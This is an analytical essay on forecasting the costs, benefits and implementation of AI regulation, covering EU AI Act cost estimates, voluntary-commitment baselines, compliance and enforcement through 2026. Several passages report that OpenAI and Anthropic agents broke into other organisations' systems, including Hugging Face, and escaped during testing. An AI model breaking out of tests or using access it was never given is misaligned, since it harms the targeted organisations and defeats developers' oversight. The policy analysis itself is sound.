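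*The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), an extract from a WIRED article posted by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, the parent organisation of the Center for Data Innovation, reports Mueller's view that the dispute depended on the share of systems that would count as high-risk. Mueller also said that his figure included the cost of quality management systems, the internal procedures companies use to make sure their products meet requirements. Commission staff had left this cost out because most companies that make AI systems already have such procedures. Setting them up would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year, so a small company without them could pay more for them than for developing its product, and the industry average is little guide to what it would face.

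CEPS had good reason to reject the €31 billion estimate, but its own 10% figure was also an assumption, and CEPS accepted that other researchers could challenge it. Both sides also left out some indirect costs. ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), a summary of Mueller's report, lists discouraged investment and entrepreneurs leaving Europe among the costs he couldn't quantify. Harrington and colleagues cite models of the whole US economy in which regulation's long-run cost is 30% to 50% higher than companies' direct spending on compliance. Such models are hard to test, but they are a reason not to treat direct spending as the full cost.

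Neither estimate is much help with frontier AI. The 2021 proposal didn't include the duties for general-purpose models that lawmakers added later, and a product that costs €170,000 to develop is a poor guide to the costs of the largest developers.

### Costs without a figure for the harm avoided

California's cost estimate for its risk assessment rules also depended on how many businesses they would cover. The rules require some companies to assess the risks of how they use personal information, and are part of the same package as the state's rules on automated decisions. According to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, state officials multiplied a single cost per business by three possible numbers of businesses, which gave first-year totals of $89 million, $177 million and $354 million. For later years, they took 15% to 30% of the average of those totals, or $31 million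 to $62 million a year.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital rules, including the AI Act. It estimated that the package would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

None of these figures for Europe or California includes the harm the rules would prevent. Renda and colleagues describe the possible harms from AI at length, from discrimination to unsafe products, but they estimate only the costs of compliance and certification. Costs are easier to estimate because analysts can count hours of work, whereas the value of preventing discrimination depends on how often it happens, how much the rule reduces it and what each case is worth.

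The FDA's analysis was more complete when it postponed parts of its produce rule, because it estimated the lost benefits as well as the savings. Saving €5 billion could be worthwhile or a serious mistake, depending on how much protection is lost. Officials who can't estimate that loss could at least publish a break-even figure, which is how large the loss would have to be to cancel out the savings.

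### What companies would have done anyway

Some of a rule's forecast benefits may occur without the rule. In 2001 Congress overturned an OSHA rule on ergonomics, which concerns physical strain at work. According to OMB, the improvement over the next three years was more than 50% larger than the benefit OSHA had forecast for ten years of the rule. OSHA's baseline was clearly wrong. OMB also took the improvement as strong evidence that the rule would have been counterproductive, which goes too far because the rule might have produced a further improvement. The forecasts for sulphur dioxide similarly missed about two million tons of reductions that came from railway deregulation and other causes unrelated to the EPA's rules.

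For frontier AI, the baseline changed several times in 2026. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training during the summer, after their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and OpenAI did so again in September. That month, six companies signed a White House accord promising internal controls and outside audits, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A forecaster who set the baseline in January would have counted on Anthropic's pledge, and even an August baseline would have left out the accord.

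The table shows what the example rule would add under different baselines. The third row assumes that companies would voluntarily adopt the most cost-effective measures, which account for a third of the cost but two thirds of the benefit.

| What companies would do without the rule | Yearly benefit the rule adds | Yearly cost the rule adds | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $180 million | $150 million | $30 million |
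| Half the work, of average value | $90 million | $75 million | $15 million |
| The most cost-effective measures | $60 million | $100 million | −$40 million |
| Everything the rule requires | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Voluntary work reduces both the benefit and the cost of the rule, so analysts have to use the same baseline for both. If they subtracted the voluntary work in the third row only from the cost, they would report a net benefit of $80 million instead of a loss of $40 million. The Commission's study subtracted the cost of existing practice from the cost of the AI Act. Anyone comparing that lower cost with the law's benefits should subtract the benefits of existing practice too.

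Companies may also stop keeping their promises. If they would adopt the most cost-effective measures and keep them up without the rule, the rule loses $40 million a year, but if they would abandon those measures without it, the rule gains $30 million. The rule is worthwhile on average if the chance that they would abandon them is above 57%, assuming that this chance is independent of the hazard.

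The rule's expected net benefit depends heavily on that assumption. In the example's dangerous world, the rule's full benefit is $756 million a year, compared with $36 million in the safer one. Suppose companies keep their promises in the safer world but break them in the dangerous one, perhaps because the most capable models are also the most profitable. The rule's expected net benefit is then about $51 million a year, more than if companies had promised nothing, because the rule still provides most of its benefit in the dangerous world and costs less in the safer one. If companies instead act only when the danger is obvious, the rule loses about $61 million a year on average.

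The events of 2026 partly support both patterns. The pauses in training followed incidents, which suggests that companies respond to danger. But under its new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, so voluntary restraint may fail when competition is closest.

Companies may also have made some of these promises to prevent a law. If so, they might do less once lawmakers had clearly rejected such a law, and a forecaster who assumed companies would keep their promises anyway would underestimate what the law would add.

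## Will a regulation be carried out as its forecasters assumed?

A forecaster predicting how AI companies will behave in 2028 has to estimate both whether lawmakers will pass a rule and how fully companies will then follow it. These estimates serve different purposes, but analysts often merge them.

The example rule for AI developers would prevent $180 million of an expected $1 billion in annual losses. If the rule has a 25% chance of passing, regardless of the level of danger, someone predicting future losses should subtract only $45 million. But a lawmaker deciding how to vote should use the full $180 million, because the decision depends on what the rule would do if it passed. A lawmaker who reduced the benefit to $45 million but left the cost at $150 million would reject a rule whose benefit exceeds its cost.

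The chance of passing matters to people deciding which bill to campaign for. The example rule's net benefit is $30 million a year, so a 25% chance of passing makes it worth $7.5 million a year on average. A weaker bill with a net benefit of $20 million a year and a 60% chance of passing would be worth $12 million.

An election can quickly change the chance that a regulation is adopted. In November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress, partly because of concerns about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys in a Financial Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). This is a reason to raise the estimated chance of a federal AI law, though the president could veto one. It is much less reason to change an estimate of how well such a law would work. Similarly, the expert panel gave a 50% chance that a government will restrict a model's first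 release by 2030, but that forecast does not cover what the restriction would achieve.

### Coverage, timing, enforcement and compliance

Implementation, the share of the intended policy effect that a rule achieves after enactment, depends on four things:

- Coverage is the share of the expected harm that comes from companies and activities the rule applies to.
- Timing is when the duties begin.
- Enforcement is what the authorities do to find and punish violations.
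- Compliance is how much of the required work the covered companies do, weighted by the harm that the work prevents.

The example rule's 60% implementation is 80% coverage multiplied by 75% compliance. Enforcement isn't a separate factor because it works mainly by raising compliance, so including both would count its effect twice. Timing isn't included because the figures describe a year when the rule is fully in operation.

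Weighting compliance by harm can change whether a rule's expected benefit exceeds its cost. Suppose three quarters of the covered companies comply, as forecast, but the rest cause half of the group's harm. Compliance is then 50% rather than 75%, and with 80% coverage, implementation is 40%. The expected benefit falls to $120 million a year. The cost is still $150 million, because as many companies are paying as before, so it exceeds the expected benefit by $30 million a year. At that coverage, compliance has to be at least 62.5% for the rule to break even.

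If compliance fell because companies did less of the work, they would also spend less. At 50% compliance the cost might be $100 million, and the rule would still have a net benefit of $20 million a year. An analyst therefore needs to know which companies fail to comply, as well as how many.

A delay usually reduces both benefits and costs. If the duties began two years late, the average benefit over the first ten years would be $144 million a year and the average cost $120 million, for a net benefit of $24 million a year. But if companies paid the full annual cost while they prepared during those two years, average costs would exceed average benefits by $6 million a year over the decade.

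### Forecasting take-up from similar policies

Governments sometimes implement a policy by offering incentives instead of imposing duties, and then have to forecast how many people will accept. *Forecasting the economic impact of new policies* (Savio and Nikolopoulos, 2009) proposes a method for this. In one example, a government wants drivers to switch to hybrid cars. It could pay 10% of the price and exempt the cars from road tax and congestion charges, or pay 40% and offer 85% discounts on those charges. It needs a take-up forecast for each plan to know what it would cost and whether it would meet the target.

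The method combines two forecasts:

take-up = weight 1 × forecast from analogies + weight 2 × econometric forecast

The econometric forecast comes from a statistical model of past data, such as a model of how car sales respond to prices. The weights depend on how much data of each type is available. If the forecast from analogies is 30% take-up, the econometric forecast is 50%, and their weights are 0.75 and 0.25, the combined forecast is 35%. If there is no usable numerical data, the analogies get all the weight.

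The analogies come from a procedure that Green and Armstrong developed, called structured analogies. An administrator describes the planned policy and recruits experts who are likely to know of similar cases. Each expert lists past cases, rates their similarity to the plan and matches their outcomes to possible outcomes of the plan. The administrator then applies a fixed rule to get a forecast, such as taking the outcome of the most similar case. The procedure is meant to stop experts from relying on whichever case comes to mind first or supports what they already believe. In Green and Armstrong's test on eight conflicts, 46% of forecasts made this way were right, compared with 32% of experts' unaided forecasts.

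Savio and Nikolopoulos didn't test the accuracy of their combined method. To do so, they needed cases in which a government had forecast the take-up of an incentive and later measured it. They asked officials at the European Commission and in the British government, but neither institution was sure what data it had. The Commission said it carried out follow-up studies only for "big money" projects.

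In his doctoral thesis, *Forecasting the Effectiveness of Policy Implementation Strategies*, Savio (2010) tested a simpler version of the analogies method on its own, in which the experts made the final forecast themselves. He contacted more than 90 people to find ten experts, who forecast the early results of three schemes that paid drivers to scrap old cars. Five experts used analogies and five used unaided judgement. The table gives their average errors in percentage points.

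| What the experts forecast | Unaided experts | Experts using analogies | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of eligible old vehicles handed in | 7.8 | 4.9 | 0.35 |
| Share of new vehicles bought through the scheme | 5.9 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| Share of the budget spent | 19.8 | 32.4 | 59.7 |

Analogies improved the forecasts in the first two cases and worsened them in the third. Across all three, the average error was 14 points with analogies and 11.2 without them, although analogies did slightly better on a relative measure that Savio also used. In an earlier experiment with eight staff from a European environment department, those who used analogies had errors about 22% larger, and many of them struggled to think of any relevant cases.

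*Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2014) describes a larger test with 55 experts and two policies in an EU country. One policy gave students up to €400 towards a laptop, and the other trained parents in internet safety. The government hadn't made any forecasts of its own. Experts who used analogies had percentage errors 8.4% smaller than those who used unaided judgement. Errors were 27% smaller for a Delphi panel, whose members revised their forecasts after anonymous feedback, and 54.4% smaller for a group that shared analogies over dinner and agreed on an answer.

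The group's result is promising, but it rests on five people, all with high expertise, answering five questions. Their average error was 43% of the true figure. If the example rule's 60% implementation estimate were off by that much, actual implementation could be anywhere from about 42% to 100%, a range that includes the rule's break-even point of 50%.

High take-up also doesn't guarantee that a policy works. About 52% of eligible parents completed the internet safety training and 31% earned a certificate, but neither figure measures whether their children were safer. The people in these studies also gained something by taking part, whereas compliance is mostly a burden for AI companies. Structured analogies might still help with AI laws if experts drew on past rules for chemicals, medical devices or data protection where compliance had been measured.

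### The timetable for AI laws

By December 2026 several AI laws had passed, but many of their duties hadn't begun.

| Law | Duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models | August 2025, with Commission enforcement from August 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent | 2 December 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier AI developers | 1 January 2027 |
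| EU AI Act | High-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Illinois law | Audits | 2028 |
| EU AI Act | AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2028 |

The EU postponed both sets of high-risk duties through the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first set was due to begin. The official reasons, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), were that technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up national authorities. The new dates apply even if the standards are late again, and Legal 500 advises companies not to count on another extension. That advice is sensible for a company that could be fined, but a forecaster should still allow some chance of a second delay, because lawmakers could amend the dates again.

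The delay also affects coverage, because a high-risk system on the market before the duties begin is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. If companies replaced or redesigned 30% of these systems each year, the duties would cover only 30% of them after one year and 66% after three. Companies could also release systems early to gain the exemption, or put off improvements to keep it. Companies that update their systems often would come under the law sooner, as long as regulators treated a new underlying AI model as a significant change.

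AI can change a great deal in 16 months, the length of the delay to the first set of high-risk duties. In October 2025, the best published result on Cybench, one of the hacking tests used in the cybercrime risk models, was 55%. Nine months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If METR was right that Anthropic made two years' progress on benchmarks in one year, 16 months at that speed would bring nearly three years' progress at the old rate. When audits start in Illinois, they will probably cover models that didn't exist when lawmakers wrote the requirement.

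### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. To avoid that fine, a company that cared only about money would spend €50 million on compliance if it thought the chance of receiving the fine otherwise was above about 8%. A large fine therefore has less effect if the authorities rarely discover violations.

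Supervision was cooperative before August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, then sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, or 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of these requests concerned security and outside evaluation. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the office.

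Those 30 companies are some of the first evidence about compliance, since the duty to publish summaries began only a year earlier. But calculating a compliance rate also requires the total number of companies that had to publish. If the total was 60, at least half hadn't complied, whereas if it was 300, up to 90% might have. The AI Office could publish the total and update the count every few months. Forecasters could then predict compliance and soon find out whether they were right, which Savio and Nikolopoulos found almost impossible for earlier policies.

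Other duties are harder to check. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three advocacy groups and several researchers argue that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU needs to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. National enforcement has also been slow. Only eight member states had named a single contact point for enforcement by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in a Chinese news report, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

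The attack on Hugging Face tested the new powers almost immediately. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU learned of the attack from a company's blog post. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Euronews report that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic by mid-October because it considered the documents they had volunteered inadequate. The Office later asked how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026).

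In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the replies. Even if proceedings opened in December, they would begin about five months after the attack, and any fine would come later. OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models since the attack. Enforcement at this speed may still deter companies, but it can't stop an incident already under way.

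### A rule written for one hazard

The Commission may not be able to punish what happened, because the agents escaped during tests and the AI Act exempts research and development before a product goes on the market. According to Constantin, lawyers told the press that this exemption covers testing. But Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Developers of the most powerful models have a separate duty to assess and reduce the risks of developing them.

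The exemption makes sense if the main danger comes from products that people buy and use, but it leaves a gap if an AI can cause harm before anyone sells it. In the example, the rule covers 80% of an expected loss of $1 billion a year. Suppose agents that escape during testing add another $600 million that the rule doesn't cover. Coverage falls to 50% and implementation to 37.5%, but the expected loss is now $1.6 billion, so the rule still prevents $180 million. The rule is still worth its cost, but more of the expected loss now falls outside it.

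The result is different if the new danger replaces the old one. If the expected loss stays at $1 billion but half of it comes from testing that the rule doesn't cover, the rule covers 80% of the other half, or 40% of the total. The benefit falls to $90 million a year, well below the cost. The dangers that the EU's high-risk duties address could shrink in the same way before the duties begin at the end of 2027. The Commission proposed them in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. Discrimination in recruitment and lending will probably still be a problem in 2027, but forecasts of how often it happens and how much the duties reduce it should be based on the systems that companies will have then.

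Lawmakers can respond to each new hazard by adding a rule, as they did in the Digital Omnibus when they banned AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. When the ban began on 2 December, the Commission's guidelines on how to apply it were still drafts, open for comment until 8 January, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Companies therefore had to comply before the guidance was final.

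A broad duty to assess and reduce risks can cover a new hazard without a new law, which is why the Commission has a basis for questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their tests. But compliance with a broad duty is harder to define, so forecasters have less information for estimating how many companies will comply. Until regulators or courts decide what the duty requires, a forecast that assumes 80% coverage and 75% compliance could be wrong about both.
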